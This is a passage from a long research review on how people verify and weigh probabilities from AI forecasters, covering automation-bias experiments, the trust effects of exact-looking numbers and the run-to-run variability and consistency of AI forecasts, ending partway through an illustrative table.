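Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking has a cost. Let a correct decision be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and suppose that a check costs C and always finds the right answer. A recruiter who checks ends up with 1 − C. If the machine's output implies a probability p that the candidate is good, a recruiter who simply follows it is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Checking therefore pays only when

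C < p < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, she should check a candidate at 60% but not one at 95%. A more precise machine produces more probabilities near 0 and 100%, so she checks less often.

An extreme case shows how this can reduce accuracy. A useless machine gives every candidate 50%, so the recruiter always checks and is always right. A better machine gives every candidate either 5% or 95%, so she never checks and is right 95% of the time. Not checking is still the better choice for her, because following the machine is worth 0.95 to her and checking is worth only 0.90 after accounting for the effort. Her employer, who suffers from bad hires but doesn't have to do the checking, might well prefer that she checked.

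Less checking is therefore a sign of automation bias only if the check would have been worth the effort. In the flight task it probably would have been, since glancing at a gauge takes only a moment. The model also assumes that effort guarantees a correct answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. If checking only improves the odds of a correct answer, it is worth less, and a sensible person will do less of it.

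### Fact-checking with a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a situation closer to the official's, because the machine's advice was a probability. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 online participants to judge 30 statements each that annotators had written from Wikipedia articles. Participants saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, which had no internet access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to make them well calibrated, and told participants so. Participants could follow a link to a Google search before giving their own probability, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

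Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when the AI gave it 50%. Some of that difference might be because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. A second round, with new participants, addressed this by showing the AI's probability for some statements and withholding it for others. Without the AI's probability, participants knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true.

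Showing the probability reduced the use of outside sources from 69% of statements to 63%, and the average time from 48 seconds to 45. The effect depended on how close the number was to 0 or 100%:

| Effect of showing the AI's probability | AI below 25% | AI from 25% to 75% | AI above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of outside sources | −7.4 points | −2.9 points | −10.6 points |
| Time per statement | −4.4 seconds | −1.0 second | −7.0 seconds |
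| Estimated accuracy of the person's own information | −2.7 points | +0.2 points | −0.3 points |

Participants cut their effort most when the AI rated a statement as probably true, but this had almost no effect on the quality of their own information. That quality clearly fell only for statements the AI rated as probably false, and even there the drop was small. Agarwal and colleagues note that Dell'Acqua found a much larger drop in effort, of nearly 40%, with more precise AI. The participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study had some protection against complacency because they learned the right answer after every statement, whereas an official who relies on long-range forecasts waits years for that feedback.

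Participants checked less, but they still used their own judgement. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Between those values, their own judgement helped. When the AI gave 50%, which offered no guidance, they were right 62% of the time.

The participants' main fault was overconfidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and the mismatch was especially large among participants who consulted no outside source. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted an equation in log odds like the one used for the radiologists, in which the correct weights are about 1. Participants gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. The radiologists,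 by contrast, gave roughly the right weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's.

People can stop checking without starting to defer to the machine. An official whose own estimate is 20% might see a machine forecast of 7%, decide she doesn't need to read the sources, and stay at 20%. She would lose the benefit of checking and most of the benefit of the forecast, yet she would look independent on measures of agreement with the machine.

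Checking can also make the final answer worse if the checker trusts her own conclusion too much. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web, compared with 73.3% for the original GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people who saw the newer model's probabilities would be right only 83.0% of the time, assuming that they responded as the 2024 participants had. For questions of this kind, having an amateur review every answer would now reduce accuracy. The calculation doesn't directly apply to an official with relevant knowledge that the machine lacks.

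### How often people follow wrong advice

A cruder test of checking is to count how often people replace their own answer with a machine's wrong one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave such a test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds they could check the recommendation by comparing the picture with a guide.

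In easy rounds when the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the general public 18.2% of the time. The raw figures are lower (3.9% and 9.0%) because they also count rounds in which the AI's advice was right and nobody could make this error.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. But the two groups also differed in skill. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the general public only 52%, about what guessing would achieve with two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a tested system's, so part of the public's 18.2% may be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. The gap between the groups remained, however, when the researchers controlled for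 practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public made hardly any distinction.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. The figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion because its denominator appears to include all the easy rounds with AI advice, and anyone who kept an answer counted as rejecting the advice. If so, participants who were right from the start would count as rejecting advice they agreed with. The experiment also gave no opportunity for errors of omission, and it recorded whether people switched answers, which is only indirect evidence of whether they looked at the picture again.

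Experts make such errors too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown to them. In each session, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

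Among the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the aided estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the error could occur only in those cases.

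Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and no group of experts judged the images twice unaided, so nobody knows how many estimates would have crossed the threshold by chance. The AI reduced the experts' average error even though harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones. This is possible because a small change counts as a reversal if it crosses 25%, while a large improvement that stays on the same side does not.

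Harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, with 19 in each condition, but their average error was 28 points with time pressure and 19 points without it. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were rushed, with the regression weight on its estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48. A busy official may likewise accept a bad forecast no more often than a colleague with more time, but make a larger error when she does.

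Evidence from a child-welfare hotline suggests that people don't accept everything a machine tells them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show wrong scores for some families. The workers often overrode these scores, and they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

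A worker who ignored the scores completely would produce a similar pattern, because correct scores match the facts of a case more often than wrong ones do. But the workers' decisions had changed when the tool arrived, so they were using it to some extent. They also had information from the call, which could make a strange score stand out. The students in the flight task had better evidence, from gauges that were never wrong, but they had to look away from the target to see it. Independent information may protect people better when they already have it in mind than when they have to look for it.

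### What checking a probability consists of

In most of these tasks, a careful person could find out fairly quickly whether the machine was right. The official can't do that with a 7% chance of halving colds by 2040, because the outcome is years away and, once known, couldn't show that 7% was wrong. She can check only how the system arrived at its number.

She could start by checking the wording of the question, because a good answer to a different question is useless to her. She needs to know which count of colds the estimate is based on, which year is the baseline, and whether "by 2040" includes 2040 itself. If success required an official national count, which doesn't exist, the 7% may partly reflect the chance that nobody could ever establish success.

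She can then open the sources. They may be out of date or fail to support the claim the system drew from them, and five articles may all repeat one press release. Reading them will catch errors of commission, but a list of sources can't show what is missing from it. To discover that the system overlooked a vaccine trial, she has to search for herself or already know about the trial. The overlooked trial is like the event that the flight aid failed to announce.

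Base rates give her a rough check on the number. If two of 50 comparable health programmes met their targets, that suggests a starting point of 4%, and the system's reasoning should include a specific reason for raising it to 7%. The reliability of this check depends on which programmes she compares. If she counts only those with a promising vaccine, the rate might be 10%, and the reasoning would need to justify lowering it to 7%.

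Units need a separate check, because a probability can hide a mistake that would be obvious in the original quantity. Suppose a system is forecasting whether the United States will have fewer than 500 million colds in a year. It finds a table showing 900,000, overlooks the note that the figures are in thousands, and returns 99%. Anyone who saw an estimate of 900,000 colds for a country of more than 300 million people would suspect an error. But 99% is a possible probability, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that it came from a misread table.

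Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters, has reported two such faults among competing bots. One was a bug in the handling of units, and the other was a bot treating an open question as already resolved. A system that makes the second mistake will tend to give a probability near 0 or 100%, because it is reporting a supposed result instead of forecasting. In the fact-checking experiment, people checked least when the machine's number was near one of those extremes. The official can catch this error by looking up whether the question is still open, which is far easier than judging whether 7% is a reasonable forecast.

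She could also ask the system related questions. If it gives 7% for success by 2040 and 9% for success by 2035, at least one answer is wrong, since any success by 2035 that lasts would also count in 2040. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the system may misread every question in the same way.

How much of this checking is worth doing depends on the decision. The official should fund her $60 million programme at any probability above 6%. Suppose an inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that lowers the estimate from 7% to 2%. At 2%, funding the programme has an expected loss of $40 million, so a one-in-five chance of avoiding that loss makes the inspection worth $8 million. If the system had given 40% and the worst plausible fault would lower that to 30%, she would fund the programme either way, and the inspection would be worth nothing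 for this decision.

The participants in the fact-checking experiment had to decide whether each statement was more likely true than false, so it made sense for them to focus on checking probabilities near 50%. The official's threshold is 6%. If she also focuses on probabilities near 50%, she will read 7% as a confident "probably not" and won't check it, although it is only one point above her threshold.

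No published experiment appears to have measured how carefully people check the probabilities they get from AI forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how a chatbot changed the accuracy of people's forecasts, but not whether people verified its claims. Agarwal and colleagues did measure effort, but their participants could often settle a question with a quick search. People might check forecasts less than those participants checked answers, because the work is harder and less conclusive. They might also check more, because they know that nobody can be sure about the future. Researchers could test this directly by planting faults in a system's forecasts, such as a wrong unit or an omitted trial, and counting how many people found them before using the probability.

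## Do exact-looking numbers win more trust?

People often trust an exact-looking number more than a round one, at least when they know little about the subject and the number comes from a person. Experienced professionals sometimes do the opposite. Most of this evidence concerns prices and quantities. In the main study of probabilities, people who read them as numbers were no bolder than those who read them as words, and some groups were more cautious. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people accept an exact probability more readily from an AI than from a person.

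### Why exactness looks like knowledge

A colleague who puts the chance of halving colds at 11% sounds as if he has worked it out, while "about 10%" sounds like a guess. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, so they expect him to say only what he has grounds for and to give as much detail as they need but no more. If he gives an exact figure, they infer that he knows it that exactly and that the detail matters. In their pilot study, 45 people compared two reports of a marathon winner's time, 2 hours 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds, and 82% thought the exact one was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind.

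Inferring accuracy from precision has some basis in how people express estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. The number of figures was informative about accuracy even when people had also rated their own confidence.

An exact figure can be evidence that a speaker knows the answer. Suppose half of all speakers know the answer to a question and half are guessing. Those who know give an exact figure 80% of the time, and those who guess do so 20% of the time. An exact figure is then four times as likely to come from someone who knows, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief that the speaker knows from 50% to 80%. A computer program usually prints as many digits as its programmer chose, whether the evidence behind the number is good or bad, so its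 exactness should leave the listener's belief at 50%.

Precision is also a less reliable sign of knowledge when speakers choose their numbers to make an impression. The essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. He is tempted to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" because other people may accuse him of claiming accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Someone who is only guessing can also add digits to sound informed.

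### Prices and quantities

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments that Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014 on whether people take exactness as a sign of confidence. In one, volunteers read answers to geography questions, supposedly from other people, and judged how confident each person had been. They rated people who gave answers such as 20.85 miles as more confident than people who gave answers such as 21 miles. In the other, participants played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, some round, such as $60, and some exact, such as $63. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the 163 paid participants then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds and preferred those who had been more exact.

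Asking people to choose between advisers can exaggerate a slight preference. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, instead measured how much people used advice. Their preregistered study of 195 people tested whether the use of advice keeps rising as it becomes more exact or falls once it is too exact. Use generally rose with exactness, though not strongly, and didn't fall at the exact end. People used advice more when they thought it was of higher quality, and these judgements statistically accounted for the effect of exactness. The study didn't vary perceived quality directly, so it gives weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effect itself.

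An exact format could improve people's accuracy by making them rely more on good advice, which they gave too little weight in most of the experiments on advice. The format does harm when the advice is poor, or when two advisers are equally good and one just gives more digits. In the colds example, one commercial system gave 7% and a second gave 8.8%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The decimal place alone is no reason for the official to prefer the second system.

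Experts can be harder to impress with exact numbers. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 people on opening prices in negotiations. An opening price usually acts as an anchor, pulling later estimates toward it. According to their review, all 49 earlier studies had found that more exact prices were stronger anchors. That consistency may partly reflect journals' preference for positive results, and nearly all the participants in those studies had been amateurs.

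In the first experiment, 223 German estate agents and 230 amateurs with no professional negotiating experience read about a house for sale. The asking price varied in precision from €980,000, with two digits before the zeros, to eight-digit prices such as €978,781.63. Participants then stated the most they would pay. Each extra digit raised the amateurs' maximum by about €30,000. The agents' maximum, on the researchers' fitted curve, rose from about €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at five, then fell to €616,000 at eight.

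A later experiment compared car mechanics with car salespeople, who knew about as much about cars but had far more negotiating experience. Some participants received the most exact price along with the seller's explanation that he had corrected an expert's appraisal to allow for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use.

| Seller's first offer | Most that mechanics would pay | Most that salespeople would pay |
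|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same exact offer with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Participants' ratings of the seller's competence explained the results better than the size of the steps people use to adjust a price. Amateurs thought that sellers who named more exact prices were more competent. Experts thought so only up to a point, after which the seller seemed not to understand how people negotiate. Under the step-size explanation, someone adjusting down from €28,000 may move in steps of €500, while someone adjusting down from €27,837.63 may move in smaller steps and stop sooner. That should affect experts and amateurs alike, but exact prices affected the two groups differently.

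The effect of the seller's reason matters for AI forecasters because they usually give reasons with their numbers. The system that gave 7% for the colds question added a four-part argument and cited 212 sources. If experts respond to forecasts as the salespeople did to prices, such an explanation could remove the suspicion that a bare "7%" might provoke. The explanation would not have to be good, since the salespeople could not check the scratch. Loschelder and colleagues left open whether an unconvincing explanation would work as well.

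People also differ in how they interpret a forecaster's confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty.

### Numbers or words for a probability

Intelligence agencies have long worried that a numerical probability looks more scientific than it is. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) turned this worry into three predictions in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who read them should support risky actions more often, react more strongly to both good and bad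 odds, or see less need to wait for more information.

They tested the predictions on 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them serving officers, and 1,458 people from an online labour market. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages, in which analysts stated probabilities in words or numbers. For example, analysts might say the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected place, or put the chance at 65%. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

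| Participants | Effect of numbers on support for acting |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three proposals | −0.10 points, not significant |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 points |
| 1,458 online participants, three proposals | −0.45 points |

Numbers made two of these groups more cautious and made none of them bolder overall. They also did not amplify reactions to good and bad odds, since adding them did not raise support when the odds were good. Among the 199 officials, support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 without.

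People may have been more cautious because the numbers were lower than they expected, not because they trusted the numbers less. Someone who reads "likely" may imagine a chance of 75% or 80%, and would then see 65% as bad news. That could explain why support fell most when the odds were middling, where a vague word is easiest to read optimistically. In the larger group of officials, numbers significantly reduced support in only one of the nine versions of the proposals, so the evidence that numbers made officials more cautious depends heavily on the smaller group.

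The study also provides little evidence about fine distinctions, because it compared "likely" with 65%, not 65% with 67%, and the numbers that replaced the words were multiples of five. It is good evidence against a ban on numbers, but it can't show whether an official would trust 7% more than "5 to 10%".

People who stated their own probabilities as percentages, however, were more overconfident than those who used words. Friedman and colleagues found this in a second experiment, which asked officials and online participants about world affairs. The difference was greatest among people who were poor at the task. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95% or 90%, whereas "very likely" can cover chances as low as 80%. The overconfidence seems correctable. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894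 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

This complicates the case for having the official write down her own estimate before she sees the machine's, because stating it as a number may make her too sure of it. If she then treats her own 20% as well founded, she will give the machine's estimate too little weight.

Format also affects how people combine forecasts. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, by Strueder and Windschitl, discusses earlier experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people given two verbal forecasts, such as "rather likely" twice, reached a conclusion more extreme than either forecast more often than people given two numbers did. An official who reads 7% from one system and 8.8% from another will probably settle near 8%. If both systems had called success "very unlikely", she might conclude that it was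 almost impossible. That would be a mistake if both had drawn on the same articles, and numbers make that mistake less likely even when their last digits mean little.

### Reading the wrong thing into a probability

Readers can also misunderstand what a clear number measures. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, examines this problem in election forecasts. News organisations used to report mainly each candidate's expected share of the vote, but many now also report a candidate's chance of winning. The two figures can be far apart. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a typical error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning. A reader who mistakes that 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide.

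Westwood and colleagues gave participants forecasts of a hypothetical race as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. People who saw the chance of winning became more certain about who would win, and many confused that number with the vote share. In a second experiment, participants played a game where voting cost them money but could help their side win. They voted less when the stated chances were more lopsided, but changes in the expected vote share had no such effect. This suggests that the format of a forecast can change behaviour as well as belief, though a game with small stakes is a weak guide to turnout in a real election.

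The official could make a similar mistake about colds by taking a 7% chance of halving them to mean that the programme will probably cut them by 7%, or that it will achieve 7% of its aim. A probability for one threshold doesn't show how likely smaller reductions are, so a programme with a small chance of halving colds could still have a good chance of reducing them by a tenth.

### The flood at Grand Forks

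In *Who Decides?* (1999), Roger Pielke analysed how officials used flood forecasts along the Red River, where a city planned its flood defences around a single predicted number in 1997.

In February, after a winter of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service's spring outlook for Grand Forks, North Dakota, predicted that the river's crest, its highest level, would be 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with average rain and snow. The city had survived a flood of nearly 49 feet in 1979, so residents could picture one of the predicted height. Workers and volunteers raised the dikes to a few feet above the predicted crest.

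A blizzard in early April brought more snow. The Weather Service kept its forecast at 49 feet until the middle of the month, then raised it several times within a few days, which left little time to raise the defences. The river overran them on 18 April and later crested at more than 54 feet. Most of the city's roughly 50,000 residents had to leave, and fire destroyed eleven buildings in the flooded centre. Damage in Grand Forks and its neighbour across the river was between $1 billion and $2 billion.

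The forecast was about five feet too low, an error of roughly a tenth. Pielke found that some people had taken 49 feet as the most the river could reach, and others as a prediction they could plan on. Publishing two figures may have added to the confusion. The 47.5 and 49 feet were each a single prediction for one kind of weather, with no allowance for errors in the forecasting method, but together they look like the ends of a range.

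The city most needed to know the forecast's typical error, which it was not given. Suppose that forecasts of this kind were right on average but had a typical error of four feet. The river would then have about a 23% chance of rising over dikes built three feet above the predicted crest. With a typical error of one foot, the chance would be about one in 700. A prediction of 49 feet could therefore mean that the city was almost safe or in serious danger. The official has the same problem, because her 7% estimate is close to her 6% threshold and she does not know how far off it might be.

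Better information about the forecast's error might not have saved Grand Forks. The city had limited time, money and clay, and residents might have refused to believe in a flood higher than any they had seen. The predicted crest was a round figure, and people can read too much exactness into a round figure if it is the only one they have. Rounding a probability from 7% to 10% would therefore not by itself make readers more careful.

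### Would people accept 11% from a machine?

Users can't see how sure a language model is of its answer, so they have to judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues measured how inaccurate these judgments are. Participants read models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability each model assigned to its answer.

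Participants generally overestimated how reliable the models' answers were, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than a measure based on the models' internal confidence. They also trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, although the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence helped participants judge the answers' reliability more accurately.

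In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer answers seemed better informed, though their length was not evidence that they were. Exactness has much the same effect in a price. People who use an AI forecaster usually see the probability itself, which removes part of the problem, but they still have to judge how good that probability is. A long report and an exact figure such as 8.8% could both raise their opinion of it. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because it did not vary the exactness of numbers and its questions had answers that people already knew.

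In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described a common objection to human forecasters, that an 11% chance of a candidate winning is too precise and "sounds fake". He predicted that if an AI gives the same number, "people will eat it up", because science fiction has taught them to expect machines to think that way. He also thought people might suspect a machine of political bias less often than they suspect a person.

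Zhang and Schwarz come closest to testing this, because they varied both the source of a number and its exactness. They asked 112 online participants to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. Some learned the selling price from a retailer. Others chose three retailers and watched a computer program appear to collect their prices and average them.

| Source of the selling price | Estimated cost below $30 | Estimated cost below $29.75 | Size of the effect |
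|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 | 0.82 standard deviations |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 | 0.10 standard deviations |

Participants stayed closer to the exact price when it came from the retailer, but exactness made no significant difference when the price came from the computer. This is consistent with Alexander's conjecture, which is mainly about a penalty. He expects people to mock a person for saying 11% but to let a machine say it unchallenged. If people ignore exactness in a machine's output, they will neither reward it, as in the experiment, nor punish it, as he expects. Loschelder and colleagues similarly suspected that the experts' reaction against very exact prices depends on having a human on the other side, whose competence they can doubt.

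The experiment is too small and too far from forecasting to settle the question. Each combination of source and price had only about 28 participants, and the evidence that the source changed the effect was modest (p just under 0.04). The two sources also differed in more than whether they were human or automated, because the computer's figure was an average of three prices, and averages are rarely round. A person who had averaged the same three prices might have seemed no more knowledgeable for saying $29.75.

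In five later studies reported in *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), consumers responded better to an AI's recommendations when the information contained precise numbers, apparently because they trusted the AI more. The effect depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the recommended products. The studies concern shopping, and they didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that a machine benefits more from precise numbers than a person would.

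Different beliefs about the machine may explain the conflict with the DVD experiment. Few people would think that a program that averages prices chose its digits to tell them something. An AI that recommends products, or writes paragraphs defending a 7% estimate, is more like a speaker, so users may interpret its numbers as they would a person's and infer that it had a reason for writing 8.8%.

Alexander's conjecture has not been tested for probabilities. An experiment could randomly credit the same forecast to a person or an AI, and randomly present it as 10% or as a neighbouring figure. Half of those shown a neighbouring figure would see 9% and the rest 11%, so that the exact figures would not also be higher on average. Researchers would then compare the weight of advice across the versions. If Alexander is right, participants should give the exact figures less weight than the round one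 when the forecast is credited to a person, but at least as much when it is credited to an AI. The experiment would need both experts and amateurs, because Loschelder and colleagues found that exact figures from people impressed amateurs and put off only professionals.

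## How exact can an AI forecaster's probability be?

Nobody can show that an AI forecaster's probability for a single event years away is right to the nearest percentage point. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the figure could often have come out several points higher or lower. The same system may give a different answer when someone runs it again or adds an irrelevant remark, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. Developers average several runs and adjust the result, which often improves accuracy but hides from the reader how much the runs differed. The exact digits can still be worth keeping, because small differences between forecasts add up over thousands of questions.

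### Running the same question again

An AI forecaster's searches can differ between runs, so two forecasts may be based on different web pages. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a case in which five runs of its system on the same question gave widely different forecasts. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America", President Trump's new name for the Gulf of Mexico, before July 2025. All five forecasts started at 50%, fell after the first searches and then diverged. The final forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The site did not make the change in time, and the lowest forecast, 28%, came from the only run in which the system found out what kind of maps the site used.

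*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that can be used to estimate roughly how much a system's forecasts vary between runs on the same question. On one set of benchmark questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1182 using one randomly chosen run per question and 0.1140 using the average of ten runs. The average score of separate runs equals the score of their average plus the variance between them, so the gap of 0.0042 implies that runs typically differed from their average by 6 or 7 percentage points. A second single-run score in the same report, 0.1199, implies about 8 points. The spread is probably smaller for forecasts near 7%, which have less room to vary, but even 3 points would be large relative to 7%.

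Murphy attributes 35% of the variation in scores across 12 versions of his system to differences between runs. That share is too high because it also includes differences in how well each version handled particular questions.

Other models' forecasts vary much less when repeated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for three forecasts on each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance lay between responses. The other 4% means that repeated forecasts for the same response still had a standard deviation about a fifth as large as that of all the forecasts together. In a test on stock returns in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), 95% of one model's answers were identical in five passes, though a repeated answer may still be wrong. Both tests gave the model the same information each time, which probably explains much of the contrast with systems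 that search.

### Changing the words or the sources

Andrews and Sarkar also tested whether irrelevant remarks affect a model's forecasts. They gave 15 models a stock's recent returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning by exploiting contradictions among the 14 answers. If the sure winnings are 2 cents per dollar staked, at least one of the probabilities must be wrong by 2 points or more, whatever the stock does.

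The average contradiction was 0.2 points for the most consistent model and 20 points for the least. When the researchers added a remark to the request, the most consistent model's contradictions grew up to tenfold. The remarks with the largest effect were that the person had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the person felt optimistic. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning had a statistically significant effect. The official who hopes to halve colds should therefore leave that hope out of her question. However, these results on added remarks come from one model and one subject, and they measure contradictions, not how far the average answer moved.

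A single source can move a forecast much further. In the Gulf of America case, the run that ended at 28% had stayed at 65% for several steps. It lowered its estimate after it found that the site used fixed map images and judged that such sites take one to three years to update. Alur and colleagues tested their system with and without search on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, and answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The comparison shows that these forecasts depend heavily on what the system reads, but it doesn't measure how much they would change if the system read a different set of good articles.

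### Contradictions between related forecasts

Researchers can test a forecaster for contradictions without waiting for outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such tests, building on earlier work with simpler ones. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely than something it implies, and the chance of two events together must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If the colds system gave 7% for success and, in a separate session, 88% for failure, the two would add up to only 95%, so at least one answer would be wrong by 2.5 points or more.

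Forecasters that did better on these checks also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks and little relationship for others. Paleka and colleagues therefore hoped the checks could give early information about the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and they published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve by 2028. But a forecaster can be consistent and still often wrong, for example if it gives every programme a 0% chance of success and a 100% chance of failure.

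*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series, along with related questions generated for each one. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the squared error for these pairs was 0.047. If that is a plain average of squared gaps, the sums typically missed 100% by about 22 points. A few very large contradictions could account for much of that figure, so most pairs may have been closer to 100%.

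Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the forecasts:

| Treatment of the forecasts | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictory totals | Change in contradictory rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Recalibrate each forecast | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Use a language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
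| Use a model trained to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Lower is better in every column. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so a buyer can't take consistency as proof of quality. Recalibration, which adjusts a system's raw probabilities with a formula, made contradictions worse, and it can create them where there were none. If a system gives each of three candidates a one-in-three chance, the formula that Alur and colleagues use would lower each figure to 23%, for a total of 69% instead of 100%.

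### How several runs become one figure

Alur and colleagues' system begins with ten separate runs, each of which searches for evidence and produces a probability with its reasoning. Another language model, the supervisor, compares the reasoning, lists the disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised probability if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and the average of the ten otherwise. The extra searches are needed because language models that only reread the ten answers did worse than a simple average and tended to give outliers too much weight.

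The last step is recalibration, for which many developers use a formula called Platt scaling:

log(final odds) = a × log(raw odds) + b

Developers usually choose a and b by fitting them to past forecasts with known outcomes. If a is above 1 and b is 0, the formula pushes probabilities away from 50%. Alur and colleagues had found that language models' forecasts stay too close to 50%, so they set a to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work. This adjustment lowered the Brier score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging had brought.

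An invented example shows what these steps can do to a single forecast. Suppose that five runs on the colds question give 8%, 12%, 16%, 22% and 32%, and that the supervisor changes nothing. The developer can average the probabilities themselves or average their log odds and convert the result back:

| Stage | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 18.0% | 16.5% |
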